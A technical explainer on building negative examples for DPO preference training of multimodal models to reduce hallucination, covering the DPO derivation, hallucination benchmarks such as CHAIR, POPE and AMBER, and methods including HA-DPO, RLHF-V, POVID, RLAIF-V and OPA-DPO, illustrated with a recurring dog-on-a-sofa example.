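# Building negative examples for preference training of multimodal models: what a single good and bad response misses, and how to do better

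## Background: hallucination and training on preference pairs

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Such models sometimes describe things that the image does not show, an error called hallucination. One common remedy is preference training, in which developers give the model a good (positive) response and a bad (negative) response to the same image and question, and adjust it so that the positive response becomes more likely relative to the negative one. The two responses form a preference pair. A person or program has to produce the negative response, and the mistakes in it largely determine which mistakes the training can correct.

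Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog on a blue sofa, with three books to the dog's left. A faithful caption is "A brown dog lies on a blue sofa with three books to its left". Three unfaithful captions each change one detail. The first changes the dog to "a cat", the second changes the blue sofa to "a red sofa", and the third changes the three books to "five books".

### How the model gets from an image to an answer

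LLaVA, an open model from 2023, has about the simplest design there is, and its successor LLaVA-v1.5 became a standard test model for hallucination research. As *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes it, a ready-made vision encoder called CLIP turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors. A small trainable projection then converts those vectors into "visual tokens", which have the same dimensions as the language model's vectors for pieces of text. The language model receives the visual tokens and the question as one sequence. Like any other language model, it then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents this as the minimal template for an open visual assistant.

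The probability of a whole response is therefore a product over its tokens. With $m$ for the image, $q$ for the question and $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the response $y$,

$$\pi(y \mid m, q) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid m, q, y_{<t}).$$

Each token depends on the image and all the text so far, and the text can outweigh the image. For example, a language model can predict a plausible next word after "a brown dog lies on a" without an image.

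The training history strengthens this tendency. LLaVA is trained in two stages, as *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes. The first trains only the projection, on images with captions, and the second trains the projection and the language model together, on images with questions and answers. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) compare the 150,000 synthetic dialogues used in the second stage with the more than 100 million examples in Flan, a text-only instruction set.

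There is evidence that habits of language cause many of the errors. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compared the mistakes of earlier captioning systems with the guesses of a model that saw only the preceding words. The systems that hallucinated more tended to make mistakes that the text-only model would also have made. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in early multimodal models. On average, about half of the hallucinated objects in an image were among the ten most frequent objects in MSCOCO, the photo collection behind most of the models' training dialogues. But not every error comes from language habits. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "language hallucination", a conclusion drawn without the visual input, from "visual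 illusion", where the model uses the image but misreads it. A red sofa in the caption could be either kind of error, and the caption alone is not enough to tell which.

### What counts as a hallucination, and the main error types

Hallucination here means any content in a response that the image does not support. This includes both kinds of object hallucination that *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes: objects that contradict the image (the cat) and objects that the image can neither confirm nor rule out (a second dog asleep in the next room). Omitting the books makes a caption less informative but is not hallucination, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by mentioning less.

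The dog photograph gives one example of each basic error type:

- The cat is an object error: the response names something that is not there.
- The red sofa is an attribute error.
- The five books are a count error.
- Books to the dog's right would be a relation error.

Published lists of hallucination types differ. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, classify number and action as attributes. Sun and colleagues treat counting as a separate category and add categories for wrong comparisons between objects, wrong inferences about the setting, and other errors, including misread text.

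Two further problems apply across this list, because they concern the circumstances in which a model errs rather than the content of the error. The first is the length of the response. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (HDPO), Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024) had LLaVA-v1.5-7B write increasingly long descriptions and found that its rate of hallucinated objects rose with the token limit. They explain that image tokens make up a smaller share of the sequence as the text grows, so the model increasingly neglects the image. Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) had found no obvious correlation between average caption length and hallucination, but their captions averaged only nine words. Hallucinated objects still tended to come late in those captions, at the sixth word on average.

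The other circumstance is a misleading question. Asked "What colour is the cat on the sofa?", a model may answer "brown" and so accept a cat that does not exist. Sun and colleagues show a real case: they asked for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle that was parked with nobody on it, and LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman. False statements in front of an ordinary request have a similar effect. When Fu and colleagues put wrong details about the image before a request to describe it, 85.1% of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 35.1% on the ordinary version of the test. (The misleading version used a sample of 200 images, so the two figures are not a perfectly matched pair.)

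### DPO: from a preference to a loss

The older way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first fit a separate reward model that predicts which response people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Sun and colleagues applied RLHF to multimodal models, using 10,000 human comparisons collected for $3,000, but their reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) for text-only models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO doesn't need a separate reward model.

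Start with a score $r(x,y)$ for how good response $y$ is, given the input $x$ (here the image and the question together). The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that one response beats the other:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

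Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters.

Next, suppose training seeks a model $\pi$ that earns high scores without straying far from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

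The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution over responses has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference probabilities and reweights them by the score,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But solving for the score gives

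$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only a difference of two scores. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and drops out. (It does so only because both responses answer the same question about the same image.)

What remains of the score is the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and the difference in brackets is the log ratio. It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely. The DPO loss is the negative log of the probability that the positive response $y_w$ beats the negative response $y_l$, averaged over the preference pairs:

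$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The same argument works for rankings of more than two responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the two-response version by the same steps.

To illustrate the loss with invented numbers, suppose the positive response is the faithful caption and the negative response is the one with the cat. Let $\beta = 0.1$, as in Fu and colleagues and in *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

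| | Log probability, reference model | Log probability, trained model | Log ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful caption | −20 | −18 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Caption with the cat | −19 | −24 | −5 | −0.5 |

The difference in implicit reward is 0.7, $\sigma(0.7)$ is about 0.67, and the loss is $-\log 0.67 \approx 0.40$. Before training, both log ratios were zero and the loss was $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss starts at this value for every pair, even though the reference model in this example assigned the cat caption a slightly higher probability than the faithful one.

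With $\beta = 0.5$, the same shift in probabilities would give a difference of 3.5 and a loss of only 0.03. A larger $\beta$ therefore brings the loss close to zero after a smaller shift, which keeps the model nearer the reference model. Each update raises the log probability of the positive response and lowers that of the negative one. The update is weighted by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.33 in the example with $\beta = 0.1$. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

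The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can decrease even when the faithful caption becomes less likely. If the trained model had given the faithful caption a log probability of −22 and the cat caption −28, the log ratios would be −2 and −9. The difference in implicit reward would again be 0.7 and the loss again 0.40, but the faithful caption would have fallen to about 14% of its former probability. Wang, Zhou and colleagues often saw the probability of the positive response fall when they trained multimodal models with DPO.

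### The tests, and which errors they can detect

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) is the oldest of the common tests. Rohrbach and colleagues defined it in two versions, one per object and one per sentence:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}.$$

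For multimodal models, the "sentence" is usually a whole caption, as in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), which allows captions of up to 512 tokens. In the HDPO paper, Fu and colleagues swap the two formulas. Their figures for LLaVA-v1.5-7B before preference training, 51.2 for $\text{CHAIR}_s$ and 14.2 for $\text{CHAIR}_i$, fit the original definitions, so the error is probably only in the text.

A program computes CHAIR by reducing each word of the caption to its singular, mapping synonyms onto the 80 object categories of MSCOCO, and comparing the result with the objects that people have marked or mentioned for that image. In "a brown cat on a red sofa with five books", the program finds a cat, a sofa and a book. Only the cat is missing from the photograph, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is one third. Changing "cat" back to "dog" lowers the score to a perfect zero, even though the color of the sofa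 and the number of books are still wrong.

CHAIR scores also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Li and colleagues prompted the same models with "Generate a short caption of the image" and with "Provide a brief description of the given image". With the second prompt, LLaVA's $\text{CHAIR}_s$ rose from 32.7 to 62.7, and mPLUG-Owl's rose from 25.4 to 76.8 as its captions nearly tripled in length. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if the prompt and the length limit match.

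Li and colleagues built POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) because of this instability. It replaces the caption with questions of the form "Is there a dog in the image?", half of which concern objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear together with what is in the picture. The last group, called the adversarial subset, is usually the most relevant for errors of association. POPE remains in use (*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) relies on it), although *H-POPE* (2024) describes what it measures as coarse-grained, and Li and colleagues themselves set aside number, attributes and position. The baseline for its headline figure, the F1 score, is about 67%, which a model reaches by answering "yes" to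 every question, even though it gets only half of them right. One early model, MultiModal-GPT, did almost exactly that on the random subset.

AMBER has a captioning part and a part with yes/no questions. The captioning part reports four figures:

- CHAIR, here averaged over responses and computed against AMBER's own, fuller object lists.
- Cover, the share of the objects in the image that the response mentions.
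- Hal, the share of responses with at least one hallucinated object.
- Cog, the share of mentioned objects that come from a list of absent things which the annotators thought a model likely to imagine.

Cover is meant to expose a model that avoids errors by saying little. The yes/no part asks about existence, attributes (state, number and action) and relations, where "relation" means only whether two objects are in direct contact. Unlike POPE, AMBER treats "no" as the positive class when computing F1, so the two F1 scores are not comparable. In the original 2023 results, LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.3 on existence, 64.6 on attributes and 65.6 on relations. The right answer to every existence question is "no", which somewhat inflates the first score. But GPT-4V, the strongest model in the comparison, showed the same order of difficulty, so a good result on object presence is weak evidence about colours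 and counts.

MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, uses open questions of eight types, including attributes, counting, spatial relations and objects that are not in the image. Text-only GPT-4, which is not given the image, compares each answer with a human-written one and a list of the image's contents. It then scores the answer from zero to six and decides whether it contains a hallucination. Its decisions agreed with human judgement in 94% of cases on responses from two models. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

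HallusionBench tests whether a model updates its answer when the image changes. Guan and colleagues pair original images with human-edited versions and ask the same yes/no question about both. If an editor turned a blue sofa red, the right answer to "Is the sofa blue?" would change from yes to no. A model that says "yes" both times scores 50% on per-question accuracy but zero on question-pair accuracy, which requires a correct answer for every version. In 2023, GPT-4V scored 31.42% on question-pair accuracy and all the other models scored below 16%, though these figures are now out of date. Many of the items are charts, maps, tables and optical illusions, so the score reflects much more than caption accuracy.

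Applied to the dog photograph, the tests could detect these errors:

| Test | Cat for dog | Red sofa | Five books | Books on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | yes | no | no | no |
| POPE | yes, if a question asks about a cat | no | no | no |
| AMBER, captions | yes | no | no | no |
| AMBER, yes/no questions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| MMHal-Bench | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| HallusionBench | if a question targets it | if a question targets it | if a question targets it | if a question targets it |

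## How a single negative response is usually made

One response in a preference pair is usually easy to get, because training sets already contain good answers to questions about images and any multimodal model will produce flawed ones. Making the other response takes more work. A builder can correct the flawed answer, add errors to the good one, or let the model write both and use some other signal to decide which is better. The choice affects which errors can appear in the negative response.

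### Correcting what the model wrote

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, start from the model's own mistakes. Their method, HA-DPO (hallucination-aware DPO), has three steps:

1. The model in training describes a photograph from Visual Genome, a collection whose images carry an average of 21 labelled objects, 18 attributes and 18 relations.
2. GPT-4 compares the description with those labels and writes a corrected version. The description becomes the negative response and the correction becomes the positive one.
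3. GPT-4 rewrites both versions, keeping the errors in the negative and out of the positive. It also turns some of the material into questions with a right and a wrong answer.

Suppose the model describes the dog photograph as "A brown dog lies on a red sofa with three books to its left". The sofa is labelled as blue, so GPT-4 changes "red" to "blue". The original and corrected descriptions differ only in the sofa's colour, because the model got the animal, the number of books and their position right. If nobody had labelled the sofa's colour, GPT-4 would have had nothing to check it against, and both responses could have contained the red sofa.

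Without the rewriting in the third step, the model's fluency dropped quickly during training, and it eventually repeated a single word or sentence. The corrections had GPT-4's phrasing and the negatives had the model's, so DPO could separate them by style alone. Fluency held once GPT-4 had rewritten both sides. The drawback is that the negative response keeps the model's mistake but not its exact words.

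GPT-4 makes mistakes too. Zhao and colleagues checked its verdicts on about 250 sentences for a hallucination test they built alongside the method. When GPT-4 had only the Visual Genome labels, 89% of the sentences it flagged contained a hallucination, and it caught 89% of the sentences that had one. Adding facts by hand raised these figures to 98% and 92%, but Zhao and colleagues describe doing this only for the test. If the training data has the same error rate as GPT-4 without the added facts, about one correction in nine changes a sentence that was already true.

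People can do the correcting instead. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to change only the wrong segments of a response. In the dog caption, an annotator would replace "red" with "blue" and leave everything else. The responses came from Muffin, an open model that was also the main model the researchers trained. Responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments.

The usual alternative is to have annotators rank whole responses. Yu and colleagues object that annotators often can't agree on a ranking, because it isn't obvious whether a caption that mentions a red sofa is better than one that mentions five books. Even a clear ranking doesn't show what the right answer would have been. Training on 200 corrected responses gave them about the same hallucination rate as training on roughly ten times as many ranked pairs from Sun and colleagues.

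When two responses differ in a single word, plain DPO gives that word no more weight than any other. RLHF-V therefore uses a weighted log probability in place of the plain sum over tokens:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_t \in y_u} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{y_t \in y_c} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|.$$

Here $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $y_c$ is the set of corrected ones, and $\gamma$ is 5. If each of the dog caption's 14 words is one token, the colour word's share of the weight rises from 1/14 (7%) to 5/18 (28%).

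The weighting made little difference. On a test with 146 items and human judges, 55.5% of responses contained a hallucination with the weighting and 57.5% with plain DPO, a difference of three responses. Number errors were more common with the weighting. The corrections themselves reduced hallucinations more, since the rate without any preference training was 65.1%.

### Writing errors into a good answer

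Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, work in the opposite direction. Their method, POVID, uses answers from LLaVA's own training dialogues as positive responses. GPT-4V, which can see the image, then writes a wrong version of each. The prompt for captions asks it to keep the main meaning and suggests three kinds of error:

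- objects that tend to appear in such scenes but are absent from this one
- wrong numbers of things, or wrong relations between them
- wrong attributes, such as colour

One published example shows two men in a small boat, one rowing and the other watching a television. GPT-4V wrote a negative response in which the men have fishing poles and both watch the television. For the dog photograph, it might add a tennis ball, change three books to five, or change the colour of the sofa. For questions that need reasoning, GPT-4V puts the error in the reasoning and changes the conclusion only where the error requires it.

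The prompt therefore allows all the basic error types but doesn't set a quota for any of them, so GPT-4V could add an object every time. A builder who needs errors in object counts would have to check how many the dataset contains.

*Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (Pi, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces BPO, which uses Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, to write the negative response instead of a stronger model. Vicuna doesn't see the image (it is prompted to pretend that it can), so it has to choose errors that sound plausible from the text alone. This is partly intentional, because Pi and colleagues want negatives that resemble what the language model would say by default.

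The worked examples in the prompt are likely to shape Vicuna's output. They change the colour of an apple, the number of people in a picture and several details of a wristwatch. Another example asks what is on the left side of a boy and changes the answer from a dog to a cat. None of the examples swaps left and right. Vicuna may still produce such swaps, but a builder who copies this prompt can't count on getting many captions that put the books on the wrong side of the dog.

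Both methods also depend on the existing answers being correct. BPO takes some of its positives from captions written by GPT-4V, and both methods draw on LLaVA's training dialogues. Yu and colleagues point out that developers generated most such instruction data with ChatGPT or GPT-4 from text annotations, which introduces some hallucinations. An error in the positive response is worse than the lack of an error in the negative one, because training then makes the error more likely relative to the negative response.

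### Spoiling the image

A builder can also make a negative response by degrading the image, so that the model relies on its language habits and they show up in the response.

BPO also makes negatives this way, by adding random noise to the image features from CLIP. In Pi and colleagues' example, a picture of a bear, the probability of "bear" falls as the noise increases, while the probabilities of words such as "person", "man" and "woman" rise until they overtake it. Zhou and colleagues add noise to the image itself. In their example, a picture of a table with a knife and a plate, the noise makes "fork" more likely than "plate" after "there are a knife and". With still more noise, the most likely word is "pixel", so the amount of noise has to stay moderate.

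POVID generates these noise-induced negatives during training. At each position, the model receives the noisy image and the correct preceding words, and its most likely next token goes into the negative response. After "A brown dog lies on a", it might choose "red" when the correct word is "blue". For the next token, it is still given "A brown dog lies on a blue", so one mistake doesn't lead to another. The resulting negative mostly matches the positive response and differs where the model relies on the image. The loss includes both this negative and the one GPT-4V wrote, so the second stage of POVID already uses two negatives for each positive.

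Zhou and colleagues also tested the two kinds separately. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the written errors alone reduced $\text{CHAIR}_s$ from 66.8 to 39.6, the noisy images alone reduced it to 50.4, and the combination reduced it to 31.8. CHAIR covers only objects, so these figures don't measure how either kind affects errors about colours and counts.

*Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces SeVa, a method that needs no existing answers. The model answers the same question about a clean image and a distorted copy. The first answer becomes the positive response and the second the negative. A program discards pairs with identical answers, which are about half of the total. The default questions come from two datasets about text in images (one sample question asks for the author of a book), so the errors probably involve misread text more often than misidentified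 objects.

This procedure doesn't check whether the positive response is true. Suppose the model wrongly calls the sofa red with both the clean and the distorted image, and with the distorted one it also miscounts the books as five. The pair is useful for correcting the book count, but its positive response still includes the error about the sofa.

The type of distortion also matters. Zhu and colleagues tried flipping, cropping and several kinds of noise. A mirrored copy of the dog photograph has the books on the dog's right, so an accurate description of the copy contains a relation error when applied to the original. If cropping or noise hides the books, the negative response is faithful but incomplete, and the pair rewards detail rather than accuracy. This may partly explain why the trained models gave longer answers on two general benchmarks.

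Zhu and colleagues conclude that medium distortion works best. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 30.5 before training, 37.2 after training with weak diffusion noise, 34.6 with strong noise, and 33.7 with flipping. But on POPE, a test of hallucination, all six distortions gave F1 scores between 86.5 and 86.8, up from 85.9 before training, so there is little evidence that the level of distortion matters for hallucination.

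### Sampling several answers and scoring them

In a later paper from the RLHF-V group, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, also have the model write both responses, but they use a second model to judge them. The steps are:

1. The model in training answers the same question several times, with the same settings and different random seeds.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate claims, such as "the sofa is blue".
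3. A program turns each claim into a yes/no question, and an open multimodal model, the judge, answers it with the image in view.
4. The score of an answer is minus the number of claims for which the judge finds "no" more probable than "yes".
5. Any two answers with different scores can form a pair. The method keeps at most two pairs per question, chosen at random, and drops some pairs so that positive and negative responses have nearly the same average length.

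Splitting the answers up makes the judging much easier. People who checked the resulting pairs agreed with the ordering 96.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% when the judge gave each whole answer a single mark.

Four invented samples for the dog photograph show what the selection does:

| Sample | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 |
| B | red sofa | −1 |
| C | five books | −1 |
| D | cat, red sofa | −2 |

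B and C contain different mistakes but tie, so they can't form a pair. The other combinations give five possible pairs. If the program keeps C over D, the positive response has the wrong number of books, and training rewards that mistake. If it keeps B over D, both responses include the red sofa, so the pair carries no information about the colour.

A builder might keep only the best and worst samples, A and D. This guarantees the cleanest available positive response but discards B and C, and C is the only sample with a count error. The pair of A and C is therefore never kept, whereas RLAIF-V's random choice keeps it with a probability of two in five.

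RLAIF-V repeats the procedure in four rounds and samples new answers from the latest version of the model each time, because DPO trains on a fixed dataset while the model's outputs change, so old negatives gradually stop representing what the model does. For the 7B model, sampling and judging took 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training took six hours.

The methods so far differ greatly in scale and in what they need from outside:

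| Method | Source of the error or the correction | Training data | Main models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | GPT-4, using image labels | 2,000 images, about 16,000 pairs | MiniGPT-4 7B, InstructBLIP 13B, LLaVA-1.5 7B |
| RLHF-V | human annotators | 1,400 prompts | Muffin 13B |
| POVID | GPT-4V, then image noise | 17,000 examples | LLaVA-1.5 7B |
| BPO | Vicuna, and noise in the image features | about 168,000 source examples | LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B |
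| SeVa | image distortion | 16,000 questions, about 8,000 pairs after filtering | LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B |
| RLAIF-V | an open judge model | 4,000 questions in each of four rounds | LLaVA-1.5 7B, OmniLMM 12B |

OmniLMM served as its own judge, so RLAIF-V doesn't strictly require a stronger model.

### The model's own errors and written ones

A response is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it, and off-policy if a person or another program did. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that this distinction explains much of the difference between the methods.

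Yang and colleagues conclude that a model is unlikely to benefit from errors it did not make itself. Suppose LLaVA often wrongly calls the sofa red but never mistakes the dog for a cat. A negative response written to mention a cat lowers the probability of a caption the model wouldn't have produced, and may leave the red sofa as likely as before.

The positive response can be off-policy too, which causes a different problem. Suppose a person's caption has a log probability of −80 under the reference model, while the model's own captions of that length have about −20. Training raises the person's caption to −50. With $\beta = 0.1$, its implicit reward is now +3. Even if the negative response's log probability hasn't changed, the pair's weight in further updates has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05. But the person's caption is still about ten trillion times less likely than one of the model's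 own, so the model will practically never write it.

Yang and colleagues go further, arguing that if the reference model gives a response a probability close to zero, the KL penalty on producing it grows without limit and DPO can never teach the model to produce it. This is a limiting case, since language models give every token some probability, and any long response has a tiny probability even if the model wrote it. In practice, off-policy positives are harder to learn from, and the difficulty increases with their distance from the model's usual wording.

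Their method, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO), tries to combine expert corrections with on-policy data:

1. The model answers a question about an image.
2. GPT-4V receives the image, the model's answer and a reference answer. It scores each sentence for hallucination and corrects the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.
3. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected and reference answers makes both more probable.
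4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which also becomes the reference model. The original answer is the negative response to both the corrected answer and the reference answer.

The loss also compares the original image with a distorted one. Yang and colleagues trained the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 on 4,800 examples. By the fourth step, the negatives come from a slightly older model than the one being trained, which is a small inconsistency.

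An experiment in the RLAIF-V paper supports the point about positives. Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on sampled pairs for the RLHF-V prompts, then replaced the sampled positives with the human-corrected ones. The share of responses with a hallucination rose from 10.1% to 25.7% on Object HalBench, which checks detailed descriptions for hallucinated objects. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model learned superficial patterns from the human text. Training on the original RLHF-V pairs gave a slightly higher rate, 28.5%, which they attribute to negatives from other models, whose mistakes had little in common with those of LLaVA-1.5.

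Other results show that the pairs don't have to come from the model being trained. POVID's written errors reduced object hallucination by a wide margin, even without the noisy images. When Yu and colleagues used the pairs sampled from OmniLMM to train four other models, hallucination fell in those models too, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself. It may matter more that both responses come from the *same* source, so that they differ in content and not in style. The trouble HA-DPO had before the rewriting step also suggests this, though none of these experiments separates the two explanations.

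Using the model's raw answers as negatives isn't enough. When Pi and colleagues paired existing annotations with LLaVA's ordinary answers, its MM-Vet score rose only from 31.7 to 32.4. It rose to 34.3 when the answers were generated from noisy image features instead. An ordinary answer may be correct, in which case the model can't learn anything about hallucination from the pair. HA-DPO, RLHF-V, RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO all include a step to check for errors.

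Of these approaches, correcting the model's own output was the most widely adopted by January 2025, according to Yang and colleagues. Builders also reuse existing data. In late 2024, Fu and colleagues took the positive responses for 4,000 of their own examples from HA-DPO, again to train LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Even OPA-DPO, the most recent method here, used models from 2023. A newer model may make a different mix of errors, so anyone who reuses these negatives should first check that the model still makes the mistakes in them.

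On-policy negatives are limited too, because they contain errors roughly in proportion to how often the model makes them. Among the segments that annotators corrected for RLHF-V, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes and 5.3% actions. With 1,400 responses and an average of 2.65 corrections in each, that is over 1,500 examples of wrong objects but only about 370 of wrong attributes and 200 of wrong actions. An error that appears in 2% of descriptions would turn up about 28 times in a dataset of that size. Sampling more responses helps somewhat. If the model wrongly calls a particular sofa red 2% of the time, ten samples have an 18% chance of including the mistake.

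The questions also limit which errors appear in the negatives. If a builder only asks for descriptions, the model is never asked about a cat that isn't in the image, so the negatives won't show its tendency to accept that the cat is there. A person or a stronger model can write that error in deliberately, however rare it is in ordinary use. Combining the two sources can also help. Yu and colleagues found that adding data from HA-DPO or RLHF-V to their own sampled pairs reduced hallucination further.

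## What one negative response leaves uncorrected

Papers that propose richer training data often begin with an objection to using a single negative response. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with one green apple as the negative, which may learn to reject green but still accept a pear or the wrong background. *Mitigating Low-Level Visual Hallucinations Requires Self-Awareness* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) argues that HA-DPO's negatives may not include every form of hallucination, and that HA-DPO and BPO are "limited to positive and negative pairs".

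These objections run together three separate claims:

- A preference pair directly lowers the probability of only the response it names.
- One recipe for negatives produces a narrow set of errors over the whole dataset.
- Several negatives for each input work better than one.

A dataset can cover every error type with only one negative per input, or repeat the same type across five negatives per input. Claims about the number of negatives per input therefore need separate evidence from claims about the range of error types.

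### What a pair changes directly

Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient of the DPO loss. For a single pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big],$$

and training moves the parameters $\theta$ in the opposite direction. The factor with $\sigma$ is the weight on the pair from the background section. The bracket sets the direction of the update and contains only those two responses. If the negative is the caption with the cat, nothing in the bracket refers to the caption with the red sofa.

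A toy model shows what happens to the red sofa. Suppose only four captions are possible, and each has its own freely adjustable score, or logit, $z_i$. The probabilities are $\pi_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which gives

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_i}{\partial z_j} = \mathbb{1}[i=j] - \pi_j.$$

The term $-\pi_j$ is the same for the positive and the negative caption, so it cancels in the bracket. This leaves +1 for the faithful caption's logit, −1 for the cat caption's, and zero for the other two. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) derives the same equal and opposite updates for the output layer of a language model when each response is a single token.

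| | Faithful | Cat | Red sofa | Five books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Faithful logit up by 1, cat logit down by 1 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Only the cat caption falls, to near zero | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

In the second row, 27% of captions contain an error, down from 60% before training, so a test would show a large improvement. But the red sofa is now the most common error. It became rarer only because the faithful caption took a larger share of the total, and it is still exactly twice as common as the five books.

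In the last row, the red sofa appears more often than it did before training. DPO can come close to this result when the model almost never writes the positive response, even after training, as with the human caption in the previous section's example. The probability that the cat caption loses then goes to the model's usual captions, in proportion to how likely they already were.

DPO also keeps lowering the probability of the cat caption after that caption has become rare. In the second row, the log ratios of the two captions differ by 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on the pair has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.45, although the cat caption has lost three quarters of its probability. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that the gradient also divides the change in each response's probability by the probability itself, which enlarges updates for responses that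 are already unlikely.

### How a correction spreads

A real model computes the scores of all captions with the same parameters instead of giving each caption its own logit, so an update for one caption also changes the scores of others.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, measured this in small text-only models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of other responses, including rewordings of the positive and negative responses that never appeared in training. During DPO, the rewordings of the negative responses lost probability faster than those of the positive ones. So training against "a brown cat" probably also makes "a cat with brown fur" less likely. This doesn't show that it would make "a red sofa" less likely, because a rewording keeps the same content.

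Shared parameters can also cancel useful training signal. The faithful caption and the cat caption both begin with "A brown", and DPO's pushes on those words cancel exactly. The captions then diverge, but both call the sofa blue. DPO raises the probability of "blue" after "A brown dog lies on a" and lowers it after "A brown cat lies on a". The model's internal state is probably similar in both places, so these two pushes may largely cancel. The model would then learn little from the pair about the sofa's colour, even though the positive response gets it right.

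Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACPO* that this overlap is especially harmful in multimodal training. The two responses often share many correct words about the image, and training against the negative response can suppress those words along with the wrong ones.

### When the positive response loses probability too

The positive response can become less likely during DPO, as the background section showed. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as a drop in the average log probability of the positive responses over training, even though the loss also falls. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

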